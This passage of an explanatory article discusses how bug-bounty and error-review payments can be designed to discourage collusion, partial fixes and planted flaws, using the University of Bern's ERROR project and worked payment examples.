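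Bad repairs are another risk. Stenberg notes that after curl announces fixes, researchers use AI to look for mistakes or omissions in them. If each repair earns a reward, a developer might fix half of a problem now and the other half next month. The payer should therefore hold back part of the payment until other people have tested the repair, and should not pay a second full reward for another fix to the same cause.

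The company could also pay more for changes that prevent a whole type of flaw. Suppose every page of a website has its own code for checking permissions. Moving all the pages to one well-tested check removes existing flaws and makes new ones harder to add. The company can judge that improvement without knowing how many pages had flaws, so developers have less reason to create flaws beforehand.

### Paying makers when reviewers find few errors

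In science, the ERROR project at the University of Bern in Switzerland pays both the reviewers who check influential published papers and the papers' authors. Reviewers receive a fee plus a bonus that depends on the severity of the errors they find. Authors receive a smaller payment for taking part, and more if the reviewers find only minor errors or none.

The author's bonus makes collusion less profitable. If a reviewer earns 1,000 for an error that the author reveals, and the author loses a bonus of 250, the two still gain 750 between them. If the author loses 1,000, they gain nothing. Raymond Chen, who paid his testers at Microsoft himself, removed the gain from collusion in the same way.

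The project is better protected than it would be by the bonus alone, because it checks papers already in print, which works like a cut-off date for code. But authors have to agree to a review, and those who suspect serious errors in their papers have good reason to refuse. The reviewed papers may therefore be more reliable than average.

Software companies could pay developers a bonus that falls with each flaw outsiders find. If each flaw earns its finder 1,000, costs 50 to plant and reduces the developer's bonus by 1,000, a developer and an accomplice lose 50 on every flaw they plant and report. But if a team of ten shares the bonus equally, the developer loses only 100 per flaw, and the pair gains 850. The bonus also stops deterring collusion once it runs out. A bonus of 5,000 is gone after five flaws, so planting a sixth is as profitable as it would be without the bonus.

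Both ERROR's authors and software developers would gain by disputing real errors, so someone independent should decide which errors count. Developers could also protect their bonus for having few known flaws by keeping outsiders away from their weakest code. The company can prevent this by deciding for itself what gets tested and requiring a minimum amount of searching before it pays the bonus.
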